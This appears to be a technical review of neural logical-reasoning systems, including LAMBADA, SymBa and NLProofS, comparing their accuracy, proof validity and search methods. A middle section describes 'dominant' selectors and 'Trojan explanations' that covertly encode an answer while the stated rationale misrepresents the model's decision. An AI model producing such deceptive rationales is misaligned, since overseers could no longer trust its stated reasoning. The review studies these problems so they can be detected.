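They compared the modular system with two baselines, both of which had the question in view throughout. The first, "Proof + Answer", writes a whole proof and then the answer. The second is an EntailmentWriter model that they extended to write an answer after its final conclusion. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

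| | Science, correct premises | Science, random premises | ProofWriter, complete | ProofWriter, no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter with answers | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

With random premises, each baseline kept almost half of its normal score on the science questions, while the modular system kept about an eighth. Creswell and Shanahan conclude that their system depends on its premises and that the baselines often answer from general knowledge or by chance. They also conclude from the ProofWriter results that only the modular system reliably uses its trace.

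The comparison is less fair than it looks, because only the modular system can abstain. The science questions in the published examples have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The baselines scored close to that, at 30.0% and 23.0%, so there is little sign that they remembered the answers. The modular system scored only 9.4%, most likely because it often returned "Unknown". If it guessed at random whenever it answered, that score would mean it answered about 38% of the questions.

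On ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan report that the system returned "Unknown" for 69.7% of questions when it was given no facts, which they say is why it scored below 50%. Abstaining was the right response every time, since the rules alone prove nothing about anyone. With the facts present, the system scored 78.3%, so it abstained on at most 21.7% of questions. The higher abstention rate without facts is good evidence that the halter responds to what the system has derived.

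The other 30.3% of the questions are a problem for the claim. The system answered them although it had no facts and could not have built a valid proof for any of them. About 97% of these answers were correct (29.5% of all questions), whereas guessing would have been right half the time.

The remaining rules probably revealed the answers. If the question is whether Anne is young, a rule base reduced to R4 and R3 still contains a rule that ends in "young". If the statement were false, the remaining rules would include one ending in "not young". A system could therefore answer correctly by reading the last rule's conclusion. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the Proof + Answer baseline takes this shortcut, and judging by the 97% figure, the modular system seems to benefit from it too. The selection model might pick R3 because it mentions being young, the inference model might then write a conclusion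 about being young without a fact to support it, and the halter might match that conclusion to the statement.

The Proof + Answer baseline scored 61.2% without any facts, clearly above chance, and adding the facts improved it by only about four points, so it probably relied on a shortcut. The EntailmentWriter baseline scored close to 50% even with the complete rule base, so removing the facts could hardly lower its score. For EntailmentWriter, the test shows only that it never learned to answer these questions.

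The comparison would have been better if the baselines could also abstain. Creswell and Shanahan built a suitable model, which writes a whole proof and passes its last conclusion to the halter, but they left it out of both tests. When neither system used search, this model was slightly more accurate overall than the modular one on ProofWriter and on the science questions, so splitting each step into selection and inference did not by itself improve accuracy.

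### Invented facts and borrowed conclusions

Creswell and Shanahan also counted the problems in which each model used a premise that wasn't in the context:

| Problems with invented facts, % | Science, no distractors | Science, with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Modular system | 1 | 0 |
| EntailmentWriter with answers | 3 | 0 |
| Proof + Answer | 10 | 60 |
| Whole proof, then halter | 15 | 23 |

They attribute the remaining 1% to selections with the wrong syntax, which a program could filter out. EntailmentWriter, which also refers to premises by label, avoids invented facts about as well as the modular system, although it sees the question and writes its whole proof at once. Most of the gain therefore comes from the labels, and little from hiding the question. On ProofWriter, even the models that were free to invent facts did so in at most 4% of problems at any depth.

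What EntailmentWriter does invent is conclusions. In one published ProofWriter example, the statement to prove is "The cat sees the cat". The premises it used include these:

- All nice things are young.
- If something is young and nice, then it sees the cat.
- If something sees the cat and the cat needs the cow, then the cat is nice.
- The cow is nice.
- The cat needs the cow.

A correct proof reaches five conclusions, each leading to the next: the cow is young, the cow sees the cat, the cat is nice, the cat is young, and the cat sees the cat. EntailmentWriter wrote only three steps. From "All nice things are young" and "The cow is nice", it concluded that the cat is nice. It then concluded that the cat is young, and finally that the cat sees the cat. These are the last three conclusions of the correct proof, in the right order, but attached to the premises of the first three steps. The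 trace is connected because every citation points to a real premise or an earlier conclusion, but none of the three conclusions follows from the statements cited for it.

The wider results fit this pattern. On ProofWriter, the baselines matched the reference proofs better than the modular system did on intermediate conclusions, but less well on selections. Creswell and Shanahan note that ignoring the order of the steps may inflate the baselines' scores, because the baselines can write a later conclusion without having derived the earlier ones.

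Restricting the inference model's input prevents it from taking the next conclusion from elsewhere in the proof. If it receives only "All nice things are young" and "The cow is nice", for example, its input doesn't mention a cat. The model can still misapply a rule to the individuals in its input, as it did with the squirrel and the mouse.

### Selection still sees the question

The selection model reads everything, including the question and the answer options. In principle, it could settle on an answer first and then choose premises that lead the other components to it. The trace would then end in that answer without showing how the selection model reached it.

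Researchers have studied this problem in simpler systems, where a selector highlights part of a text, such as a film review, and a predictor classifies the text from the highlighted words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call a selector dominant if it makes an implicit decision and then steers the predictor towards it. They also describe Trojan explanations, in which a highlight encodes the answer in a way that readers would not notice, such as through its position in the text. To see whether this could happen, they trained a classifier to predict the decisions of existing systems from only the positions of the highlighted words. It beat random guessing. On one set of film reviews, it predicted one system's decisions correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jacovi and Goldberg say this doesn't prove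 that the predictors used the positions, only that nothing in the design prevents it.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, where a hidden classifier reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive. The selector then highlights the first word if the decision was "positive" and the first two words if it was "negative", and the predictor learns to count the highlighted words. The prediction depends entirely on the highlight, but the highlight doesn't explain the classifier's decision. They also tested two real systems by replacing single words with near-synonyms. Roughly 30% of the replacements changed which words the selector highlighted, even though the prediction stayed the same.

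A proof is harder to misuse in this way than a highlight. R4, F2 and R3 show that Anne is young, whereas the words "first two" don't show that a review is negative. If every step is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises no matter why the system chose them. A dominant selector would make the trace a poor account of how the system reached its answer, but the proof would still be sound.

An invalid step removes that protection. A selection model biased towards the answer "true" could pair R2 with "Anne is rough" and "Bob is quiet", and the inference model might then write "Anne is kind". There is no evidence that this explains the three faulty traces among the top ten. The selection model may instead have mixed up the individuals, which would produce the same trace.

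The selection model has more opportunity to steer the reasoning on the science questions, because it may have learned the answers in its original training. The test with random premises shows that it can rarely steer the system to an answer without suitable premises, but shows little about what happens when they are available. The test used the version of the task without distractors, in which all the normal premises come from the proof of the correct answer. For example, when the question asks which material sound travels through fastest, the only premises are that steel is a solid metal and that sound travels fastest through solids. Almost any way of combining them leads to "steel". A more demanding test would supply premises that contradict common knowledge and check whether the system follows them.

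FaiRR's two selectors also receive the statement to be proved, so neither is free of the problem.

### Faithful, valid and true

Some of the disagreement is about the word "faithful". Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computations mirror the definition of logical validity. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the more common meaning, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's actual reasoning. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) use this second meaning in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* when they object that a chain of thought does not necessarily reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

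The trace about the red mouse is faithful in the common sense of the word, at least from the selection onwards, but it is invalid. The system derived "the mouse is red" from the premises it listed, and the halter answered from that conclusion, so the answer would presumably have changed if the conclusion had been that the mouse is not red. A reader can check the trace and find the exact step that went wrong, which is an advantage over an answer with no trace. But they would accept the bad proof if they assumed that faithful means correct.

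The reverse is also possible, since the all-at-once ProofWriter can write a valid proof that did not influence its answer. Anyone who checked such a proof could rely on it, but they would not learn from it how the model reached the answer or whether the next answer will be sound. Whether the conclusion is true also depends on the premises, which no component of Creswell and Shanahan's system checks.

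Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge most of these limits. They say the inference model may draw a nonsensical conclusion if the selection model gives it two unrelated statements. To address this, they search over several traces and use the value function to filter out poor ones, but they say this still doesn't guarantee that every step is logically correct. They also assume that the question comes with all the premises needed to answer it, which they expect to be unlikely in most real settings. For future work, they propose retrieving premises from a larger source. Labels would then show which retrieved sentence each step used, but a person would still have to judge whether that sentence was true.

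## Reasoning forward from the facts or backward from the goal

Creswell and Shanahan's system reasons forward from the facts, as do Selection-Inference, FaiRR and the iterative ProofWriter. Kazemi and colleagues argue that this direction makes selection harder than necessary. Their system, LAMBADA, works backward from the goal to the facts.

### Both directions on the Anne example

Each step in the Anne example uses one rule and one or two facts, so a forward reasoner has to pick two or three of the eight sentences. There are 28 pairs and 56 triples, or 84 possible selections. Adding one new fact raises the total to 120. A selector that can tell rules from facts has fewer options (30 at first, then 50), but the number still grows with every new conclusion.

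No practical system tries every set. Selection-Inference picks one sentence at a time, so it scores the eight sentences at most three times in its first step. Kazemi and colleagues point out that it can't repair a bad first pick, such as a rule whose conditions the known facts don't yet meet.

Backward chaining doesn't have to pick a set. It takes one goal at a time and compares it with each fact, then with the conclusion of each rule:

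| Goal | Matching fact | Rules with this conclusion | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is young | None | R3 | New goal: Anne is kind |
| Anne is kind | None | R2, R4 | R4 is shorter, so the new goal is: Anne is rough |
| Anne is rough | F2 | Not needed | The proof is complete |

The search covers only "young", "kind" and "rough", and makes at most 19 comparisons. If it tried R2 first, it would also have to prove that Anne is quiet and therefore that she is cold, and it would find proof A. Adding 99 more people like Anne would add no goals, but the search would have to check more facts for each goal.

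Backward chaining also fails to prove "Bob is young". Both rules for "kind" lead to the sub-goal "Bob is rough", which matches no fact and no rule's conclusion. The search therefore returns "unknown" after considering only "young", "kind", "rough" and "quiet".

An exhaustive forward reasoner would have to derive all five new facts before giving that answer. If a forward reasoner that selects its steps hasn't reached the goal after five steps, it can't tell whether the goal is unprovable or it chose its steps poorly. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, still list picking the wrong rule and failing to recognise when to stop among the common mistakes of language models on such questions.

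### How LAMBADA works

In LAMBADA, an ordinary program runs the search and calls a language model for four small jobs. The model is PaLM 540B, with a few worked examples in the prompt for each job:

- **Fact Check** looks for a fact that proves or disproves the goal. One prompt picks the most relevant fact, and another judges whether it settles the goal. If it doesn't, the program removes that fact and tries once more.
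- **Rule Selection** finds the rules whose conclusions match the goal. One prompt lists the conclusion of every rule, which the program needs to do only once per rule base. Another compares those conclusions with the goal.
- **Goal Decomposition** turns the conditions of a rule into sub-goals. From R2 and "Anne is kind", it produces "Anne is quiet" and "Anne is rough".
- **Sign Agreement** checks whether the goal and the rule's conclusion are both positive or both negative. For the goal "Anne is not young", R3 matches but has the opposite sign, so proving that Anne is kind disproves the goal.

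The program combines them as follows, where D is the number of rule applications it may still make on the current path:

```
PROVE(goal, D):
    if Fact Check settles the goal:  return "proved" or "disproved"
    if D = 0:                        return "unknown"

    rules = Rule Selection(goal), shortest first
    for each rule in rules:
        sub-goals = Goal Decomposition(rule, goal)
        if PROVE(g, D − 1) = "proved" for every sub-goal g:
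            if Sign Agreement(rule, goal):  return "proved"
            otherwise:                      return "disproved"

    return "unknown"
```

This is a depth-first search, which follows one rule as far as it can before trying another. The loop over rules matches the "or" function of classical backward chaining, as *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) describes it, and the requirement to prove every sub-goal matches the "and" function. Neural theorem provers have the same two functions. The program tries shorter rules first because they usually have fewer conditions.

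With D = 2, LAMBADA can find proof B of "Anne is young". It can't find proof A, because it reaches "Anne is quiet" with D = 0 and so can't apply R1. The limit guarantees that the search ends, and it is easier to set than Selection-Inference's number of steps because it only has to be high enough. But it means that "unknown" can also be the result when a proof is too deep, not only when there is no proof or a module missed a fact or rule that the proof needed.

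Different branches often lead to the same sub-goal, as "Bob is rough" did above, so LAMBADA stores its results in a cache. The cache takes depth into account. A goal proved with D = 2 is also provable with D = 3, and a goal unknown with D = 3 is also unknown with D = 2. Each module has its own cache as well, so a repeated question doesn't need another call to the model.

The search can also loop. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from ProofWriter in which the goal is to determine whether Gary is red. Working backward, he is red if he is round, round if he is nice, and nice if he is rough and blue. He is blue if he is rough, or if he is red and quiet. If the search used the second of these rules for "blue", it would have to prove that Gary is red, which is the goal it started with. LAMBADA keeps a list of the goals on the current path and abandons a branch when one repeats, but it recognises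 only exact repeats. In one published trace, the search reached "Dave is green" while trying to settle the negation of that sentence, and continued down the branch.

### LAMBADA's accuracy

Kazemi and colleagues compared LAMBADA with chain of thought and Selection-Inference, all using PaLM 540B. They report relative improvements, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 72% would be a 44% gain.

| Test | Possible labels | Gain over chain of thought | Gain over Selection-Inference |
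|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | Proved, disproved, unknown | 44% | 56% |
| PrOntoQA, 5 steps | Proved, disproved | 37% | 113% |
| ParaRules | Proved, disproved, unknown | 43% | Not tested |

The 113% gain is over a very weak baseline. Selection-Inference answered "disproved" so often on the five-step PrOntoQA questions that it did worse than a system that always answered "proved". The scoring on two-label tests also helped LAMBADA by counting "unknown" as "disproved", which gave it credit on a disproved goal even if its search had found nothing. Selection-Inference had the same advantage, but chain of thought did not. The three-label results are better evidence, and LAMBADA's lead there is large.

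When LAMBADA answered "proved" or "disproved", it was mostly right. In some of its errors, it missed an existing proof and answered "unknown". The results also held up when Kazemi and colleagues replaced the names, adjectives and verbs in ProofWriter, or reworded the rules so that "rough things are blue" became "It is a truth that rough things are always blue as well".

On ProofWriter questions without the "unknown" label, chain of thought was competitive with LAMBADA and lost little accuracy as proof depth increased. This accuracy is misleading, because only 28% of the 50 correct chain-of-thought answers checked earlier had a correct proof. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct in a similar check. Chain of thought invented facts and rules, ignored some of a rule's conditions, and drew conclusions that didn't follow.

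The dataset contains clues that make such answers more likely to be correct. In 9.2% of the questions that needed at least one step, a rule's conclusion was identical to the goal, and 98.9% of those goals were provable. A model could do well on these questions by finding the matching rule and ignoring its conditions. The word "not" was another clue, because most goals containing it were disproved and most others were proved. Adding questions labelled "unknown" largely removes this clue.

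Selection is still the weak point when a system reasons backward from the goal. Kazemi and colleagues tested each module separately on about 100 examples, and Rule Selection did worst, followed by Goal Decomposition. Fact Check was right 94% of the time with one attempt and almost always with two. With the smaller PaLM 62B, Fact Check and Rule Selection, which both have to compare a goal with a whole list of sentences, got much worse, while the other two modules barely changed. With PaLM 8B, all four got much worse, some almost to the level of guessing.

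### How much of the gain comes from direction

Kazemi and colleagues argue that forward chaining gets harder as it proceeds, because each conclusion lengthens the list of sentences. They examined provable five-step PrOntoQA questions on which Selection-Inference had failed, and found that the share of its inferences belonging to the correct proof fell with each step.

This fits their explanation, but Saparov and He found that a model that leaves the correct path often fails to return, which would produce the same decline even if the list never grew. The list grows by only four sentences before the fifth inference, which seems too few to make selection much harder. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the later steps go wrong in general.

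Selection-Inference also repeated inferences. On depth-5 ProofWriter questions where it wrongly answered "unknown", 71% of its runs had at least one redundant inference. All five inferences were identical in 7% of these runs, and there were only two different ones in another 10%. This wasted much of a limited number of steps. Forward chaining can avoid the problem if a program rejects any conclusion already on the list, much as LAMBADA's cache avoids repeated work.

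Working backward does not seem to be enough to explain LAMBADA's success, because chain of thought did not improve when it was written backward. Kazemi and colleagues tested this with worked examples that started from the goal and ended with the premises. Answer accuracy was about the same as for ordinary chain of thought, slightly lower with the "unknown" label and slightly higher without it, but the backward proofs were correct much less often.

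One likely reason is that a model writing backward has to choose a rule before checking whether its conditions hold. If it chooses R2 to prove "Bob is kind", only later steps can show that nothing makes Bob rough. LAMBADA's program can then go back and try another rule, but a model writing a single proof may invent the missing fact. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) describes chain of thought as mainly forward reasoning and notes that the backward experiment did not explicitly teach the model to reason backward. Better instructions might therefore have helped.

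Besides reasoning in the opposite direction from Selection-Inference, LAMBADA can backtrack, keeps a record of what has failed and checks for loops. He and Roy's LogicTree, which searches forward with backtracking and a shared store of conclusions, did far better than Selection-Inference when both used the same language model. The existing results support LAMBADA's design as a whole, but they don't show how much of its advantage comes from starting at the goal. A fairer test of direction would use the same search program in both directions.

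### SymBa and what LAMBADA leaves out

In *SymBa*, Lee and Hwang (2024) argue that LAMBADA is an incomplete version of backward chaining. They compare it with SLD resolution, the algorithm behind Prolog, and find that LAMBADA doesn't track variables properly. Their example has three facts (Alan is young, Bob is young, Bob is round) and one rule, "If someone is young and round, Charlie is cold."

To prove that Charlie is cold, SLD resolution needs one person who is both young and round. It tries Alan, finds that he isn't known to be round, then goes back and tries Bob. LAMBADA checks separately whether someone is young and whether someone is round, so it can use Alan for the first condition and Bob for the second. The conclusion happens to be true here, but LAMBADA could reach it the same way if Bob were not young. Creswell and Shanahan's trace about the red mouse contains the same mistake.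 The mistake doesn't arise in the Anne example because each rule concerns one person, and the goal names that person.

SymBa, short for "symbolic backward chaining", gives control to an SLD solver, a conventional program that handles variables and backtracking exactly. The solver starts with an empty database, so it can't prove anything. Whenever it gets stuck on a goal, it asks a language model to find a fact or rule in the text that could help and translate it into logic. On the Anne example, with ":-" meaning "if", a run could go like this:

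```
Goal the solver can't prove     Statement the language model supplies
is(anne, young)                 R3:  is(X, young) :- is(X, kind)
is(anne, kind)                  R4:  is(X, kind) :- is(X, rough)
is(anne, rough)                 F2:  is(anne, rough)
```

After each reply, a program checks that the new statement has the right syntax and matches the goal. The solver then tries again and stops when it has proved the original goal or every path has failed. The steps of the proof are always valid, but a premise can be wrong if the model mistranslated it.

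The model is also given the goal, so it may write the statement the solver needs even if the text doesn't support it. If it wrote "is(anne, young)", the statement would pass both checks and end the proof. Lee and Hwang saw models invent statements in this way. They added examples to the prompts in which the correct reply is that nothing in the text applies. Without those examples in the search prompts, accuracy fell by 8.8 points on ProofWriter and 29.8 points on the rule bases about birds and electric circuits.

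They tested SymBa on logic questions, family relationships and arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test | Chain of thought | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 70.5 | 69.7 | 79.8 |
| Birds and electric circuits | 81.2 | 83.4 | 94.4 |
| ParaRules | 60.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
| PrOntoQA | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 84.5 | 73.8 | 84.3 |
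| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 94.2 | 0.0 | 63.8 |

SymBa is clearly ahead on the first three tests, while LAMBADA does no better than chain of thought on ProofWriter, ParaRules or PrOntoQA. LAMBADA scores zero on arithmetic because it can't pass a calculated number from a sub-goal back up to the goal. SymBa can, but it still scores about 30 points below chain of thought. Word problems rarely come with explicit rules, so the model has to write the equations itself, and working backward in logical notation seems to make this harder.

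LAMBADA's low score on ProofWriter comes mainly from questions whose proofs involve negation:

| ProofWriter questions (number) | LAMBADA, % correct | SymBa, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Proof involves negation (97) | 4.7 | 72.2 |
| Proof has no negation (76) | 73.2 | 59.6 |
| No proof exists (127) | 98.2 | 97.4 |

Lee and Hwang explain that LAMBADA can require all of a rule's conditions to hold but cannot handle "or". For example, proving that Bob is not kind under the closed-world assumption means showing that he fails at least one condition of every rule for kindness, which requires an "or" over each rule's conditions.

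The criticism is correct, but the test is harsh. Kazemi and colleagues designed LAMBADA for the open-world version of ProofWriter, in which the right answer for "Bob is not kind" is "unknown". Lee and Hwang used the closed-world version, so some of the failures probably reflect the change of task. The figures also seem to contain an error. The weighted average of the three LAMBADA scores is 61.6%, but the published overall score is 69.7%. If the overall score and the other two scores are right, the score with negation should be about 30%.

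LAMBADA did better than SymBa on proofs without negation. SymBa is weak at finding rules. In a separate test on ProofWriter, its search module found 92% of the relevant rules that name a specific individual but only 51% of general ones such as "All young people are cold". If the module misses a rule, the solver treats the goal as unprovable and returns "false".

To test the value of tracking variables, Lee and Hwang turned off the part of the solver that passes a variable's value from one condition to the next. Accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 84.3% to 68.3%, but accuracy on ProofWriter stayed about the same. They also read 30 proofs of correct answers for each system on four of the tests. On ProofWriter, 90% of the proofs were correct for both LAMBADA and SymBa. On CLUTRR, 13% were correct for LAMBADA and 100% for SymBa. LAMBADA had often linked a person to the wrong relative and still given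 the right answer.

Least-to-most prompting, another method in the comparison, breaks a question into simpler ones and answers them in order, but it can't backtrack. It answered 71.5% of the ProofWriter questions correctly, slightly more than LAMBADA, but only half of its proofs that were checked were correct.

### Backward without sentences, and both ways at once

*Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) builds proofs backward with a small trained model, RoBERTa. Like PRover, the system produces a graph of facts and rules and writes no intermediate conclusions. It starts with the question and repeatedly chooses an existing node and a fact or rule to attach to it. For proof B, it would attach R3 to "Anne is young", R4 to R3 and F2 to R4. It then signals that the proof is finished, removes the question and reverses the arrows.

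On the RuleTaker questions that PRover used, this system got 93.5% of proofs right, compared with 87.1% for PRover. At depth 5, it got 81.7% right and PRover got 65.1%. Choosing which fact or rule to attach was harder than choosing which node to extend. When Qu and colleagues supplied the correct fact or rule each time, proof accuracy rose to 99.6%, but supplying the correct node raised it only to 95.6%. These proofs are not faithful, because the model predicts the answer before it starts the proof. Removing the answer from the training task left proof accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.7%.

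*METGEN* searches in both directions on EntailmentBank. A forward step combines two sentences into a conclusion. A backward step takes the goal and one sentence and writes the missing premise. For example, suppose the goal is that the mass of the earth causes the pull of gravity on the earth, and one fact is that the earth is a kind of planet. A backward step could produce "the mass of a planet causes the pull of gravity on that planet", which becomes the new goal.

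METGEN uses separate modules for three kinds of inference: replacing a general term with a specific one, combining details from two sentences, and applying an if-then rule. A controller first filters out facts that look irrelevant, then scores every possible forward and backward step. After the modules carry out the highest-scoring steps, the controller scores the results and keeps those that seem closest to a complete proof. METGEN outperformed the previous best model on EntailmentBank with 9% as many parameters.

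A backward step is riskier here than in a formal rule base. R3 states what would make Anne young, so LAMBADA only has to read the rule's condition. METGEN has to guess a sentence that would complete the inference, and its guess may be false or impossible to prove from the available facts. Forward steps can help by showing what those facts support.

### When forward chaining is the better choice

Backward chaining needs a goal. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that LAMBADA can't answer "What color is Fiona?" because there is no statement to prove or disprove. It could test colours one at a time if it were given a list. A solver that handles variables can also work from a goal that contains an unknown. SymBa answers arithmetic questions by trying to prove "answer(X)" and reporting the value of X, and it would find Anne and Bob if given the goal "is(X, tall)". But a request such as "What follows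 from these facts?" doesn't specify the form of the answer, so it suits forward chaining, which can list the conclusions without a goal.

Forward chaining can also be better when many rules have the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues call backward reasoning more efficient because it searches a smaller space, but this depends on the rule base. Suppose 50 rules conclude "kind", each with a different condition, and Anne meets only the condition of R4. A backward search might try the other 49 conditions first, and there could be several rules that conclude each one. A forward search that starts from "Anne is rough" only has to find the rules that have being rough as a condition.

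Kazemi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of forward search with an example that has five rules, all concluding that someone is white, and seven sentences about a person called Anne. They say a forward reasoner has to find the rule "Cold, round people are white" and the two facts that match it. But Anne is also kind, green and big, so the rules for kind, green people and for big, green people work too. A forward reasoner therefore has three good selections, while a backward reasoner that takes the rules in order would try two that fail before it reaches one that works.

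A large number of facts can also slow down a backward search. If a rule's first condition is that someone is young and the rule base lists 1,000 young people, a backward solver may have to test each of them against the next condition. Lee and Hwang say that a simple backward search could need a great deal of computation to answer questions over large collections of facts, and they suggest combining backward and forward reasoning.

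One established way to combine the two directions is the magic set method from database research, which *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tries with language models. A backward pass first identifies the facts and rules that could matter to the question, and forward chaining then uses only those. For "Anne is young", the backward pass would keep F1, F2 and R1 to R4, and drop F3 and R5. The forward pass would then derive that Anne is quiet, kind and young, without working out who is tall.

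## Searching for a proof with a verifier

Each added step in a proof is another chance to make a mistake, whichever direction the system reasons in. At 95% accuracy per step, a five-step proof is right only about 77% of the time. A system can improve these odds by writing several candidates for each step and keeping the best. Two independent attempts at a step would both fail only once in 400 cases, so a system that made two attempts and could always recognise a correct one would get about 99% of its five-step proofs right.

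A model's attempts at a step tend to share the same mistake, and good steps are also hard to recognise. One kind of model used to recognise them, a verifier, judges whether a single step is valid. Another, a value function, scores how promising a partial trace is.

### Beam search with a value function

The selection model in Creswell and Shanahan's system samples its output, so a second run on the same question can pick different premises and lead to a different conclusion. The possible traces form a tree, which the system explores by beam search:

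```
start with one empty trace
repeat until every kept trace has halted:
    for each kept trace:
        generate P candidate next steps by selection and inference
    score each extended trace:
        log P("correct" | context, question, steps so far)
    keep the B traces with the highest scores
```

The value function is another fine-tuned copy of Chinchilla. Its prompt ends with "The above reasoning steps are", and the score is the log probability that the next word is "correct".

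The positive training examples are reference proofs cut off after each step. To make a negative example, Creswell and Shanahan replace one of the supporting sentences with a random one from the context, then let the inference model write a conclusion. In the first step of proof B, they might keep "Rough people are kind" but replace "Anne is rough" with "Bob is quiet". The inference model might then write "Bob is kind", and the training target would be "incorrect". This method needs no human labelling, and it produces the kind of error the system makes when it selects the wrong sentences.

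For the score, a step counts as correct only if it is valid and lies on the shortest reference proof. "Anne is quiet" follows from R1 and F1 and is part of proof A, but it counts as incorrect because proof B is shorter. A low score can therefore mean that a step is invalid, or that it is valid but not on the shortest proof. This makes sense when searching for an answer, but it is less useful for checking whether a finished trace is sound.

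A high score doesn't guarantee a good trace either. Three of the ten highest-scoring ProofWriter traces contain an invalid step. The top one is valid, but it derives "the rabbit needs the rabbit" three times in a row. Creswell and Shanahan explain that the dataset's own proofs often repeat steps.

Search still improved accuracy a great deal. The table compares the modular system with a model of the same size that writes whole proofs. Both use the halter to produce the answer.

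| ProofWriter, % correct | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, no search | 98.3 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 38.4 | 78.3 |
| Modular system, with search | 99.4 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 88.1 |
| Whole proof, no search | 97.0 | 93.1 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 79.9 |
| Whole proof, with search | 98.7 | 96.0 | 90.3 | 56.8 | 85.4 |

If every step were as reliable as the modular system's single step at depth 1, its accuracy at depth 5 without search would be about 92%. It was actually 38.4%, so the individual steps must be harder in deep problems, which fits the earlier evidence that selection needs planning. Search raised accuracy by 25 points at depth 5 but only about one point at depth 1. Most of the gain probably came from questions on which the system would otherwise have returned "Unknown", since it was nearly always right when it did answer.

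The modular system overtook the whole-proof model only once it could compare several traces.

A value function trained on EntailmentBank's science proofs also raised ProofWriter accuracy to 88.0%, almost the same as with one trained on ProofWriter itself. What it learned therefore can't have depended much on ProofWriter's templates.

The results on science questions are less favourable to the modular system:

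| | No distractors, % correct | With distractors, % correct | With distractors, % of problems with invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, no search | 72.4 | 55.9 | 0 |
| Modular system, with search | 83.2 | 72.9 | 0 |
| Whole proof, no search | 78.5 | 60.3 | 23 |
| Whole proof, with search | 82.9 | 76.2 | 40 |

With distractors, the whole-proof model was ahead even when both systems used search. But search also raised the share of problems in which the whole-proof model invented facts, from 23% to 40%. This is probably because the replacement premises in the negative examples all came from the context, so the value function was never trained to reject an invented one. It could give a high score to a trace that led neatly from a made-up fact to an answer. The modular system avoids this problem because it selects premises by label.

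### Showing the goal and checking afterwards

Creswell and Shanahan hide the question from the inference model so that it can't copy the goal. Yang and colleagues argue that the model then writes many valid steps that don't help prove the goal. For example, it might derive that Anne is tall when the goal is "Anne is young". If the model knows the goal, it writes relevant steps, but some of them are invalid.

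The problem is worse in ordinary prose. A ProofWriter rule and a matching fact have one obvious conclusion, while two sentences about science can support many. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why stepwise methods had done well on template-generated English but not on EntailmentBank.

Their system, NLProofS, lets the model see the goal and then checks what it writes. It has three parts:

- The prover, a T5 model with about 740 million parameters, receives the goal, the supporting sentences and the proof so far. It writes several candidates for the next step.
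- The verifier, a RoBERTa model, receives only the premises and conclusion of one step. It gives the step a validity score between 0 and 1.
- A search program combines the steps into the proof with the highest overall score.

In one example, the goal is to prove that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase occurs 28 days after it last occurred. EntailmentWriter concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2, a date that isn't in the premises. NLProofS concluded that it will occur 28 days after the last new moon. Because the verifier doesn't receive the goal, it can't give an invalid step a better score for reaching the goal.

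The verifier needs examples of invalid steps, and reference proofs contain none. Yang and colleagues create them automatically by altering valid steps. The table applies their methods to the step from "Rough people are kind" and "Anne is rough" to "Anne is kind":

| Change | Resulting negative example | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a premise | Rough people are kind, so Anne is kind | Both |
| Replace a premise with a similar distractor | Rough people are kind and Anne is cold, so Anne is kind | Both |
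| Copy a premise as the conclusion | Rough people are kind and Anne is rough, so Anne is rough | EntailmentBank |
| Negate the conclusion | Rough people are kind and Anne is rough, so Anne is not kind | RuleTaker |

Yang and colleagues create negative examples by removing or replacing a premise and keeping the conclusion, whereas Creswell and Shanahan have the inference model write a new conclusion. Keeping the conclusion suits a prover that is given the goal, because its typical mistake is to write the conclusion it needs and attach premises that don't support it. Yang and colleagues also count a step as negative if its conclusion copies a premise. Such a step is technically valid, but models tend to repeat a premise when they can't find a conclusion, so even this verifier is not a pure test of validity.

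### Scoring and searching the proof graph

NLProofS gives every sentence in a proof a score, starting from the leaves:

```
score(given premise) = 1
score(conclusion)    = min(score of the step, scores of its premises)
score(proof)         = score(goal)
```

The score of a step is the average of the verifier's score and the probability that the prover assigned to the step. A proof's score is then the lowest score of any of its steps. Here are the two proofs of "Anne is young" with invented step scores:

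| | Step scores | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Proof B | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Proof A has a higher minimum score than proof B but a lower product. If the scores were independent probabilities that each step is valid, their product would be the probability that the whole proof is valid, and B would be the better choice. The minimum ignores length, as it does in the neural theorem provers, so a proof with five steps at 0.95 still scores 0.95. Yang and colleagues call the minimum just one simple option and leave others to future work.

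The search begins with a proof that the prover writes without any search. Suppose this is proof B. The program stores it in a graph, in which each conclusion has a score and a link to the one step that currently supports it. In each round, the program takes a random part of the graph as a partial proof and asks the prover to continue it. The search could then find proof A as follows:

| Step | Step score | Score of conclusion | Effect on the graph |
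|---|---|---|---|
| R4, F2 → Anne is kind | 0.88 | 0.88 | Part of the initial proof |
| R3, Anne is kind → Anne is young | 0.97 | 0.88 | Part of the initial proof |
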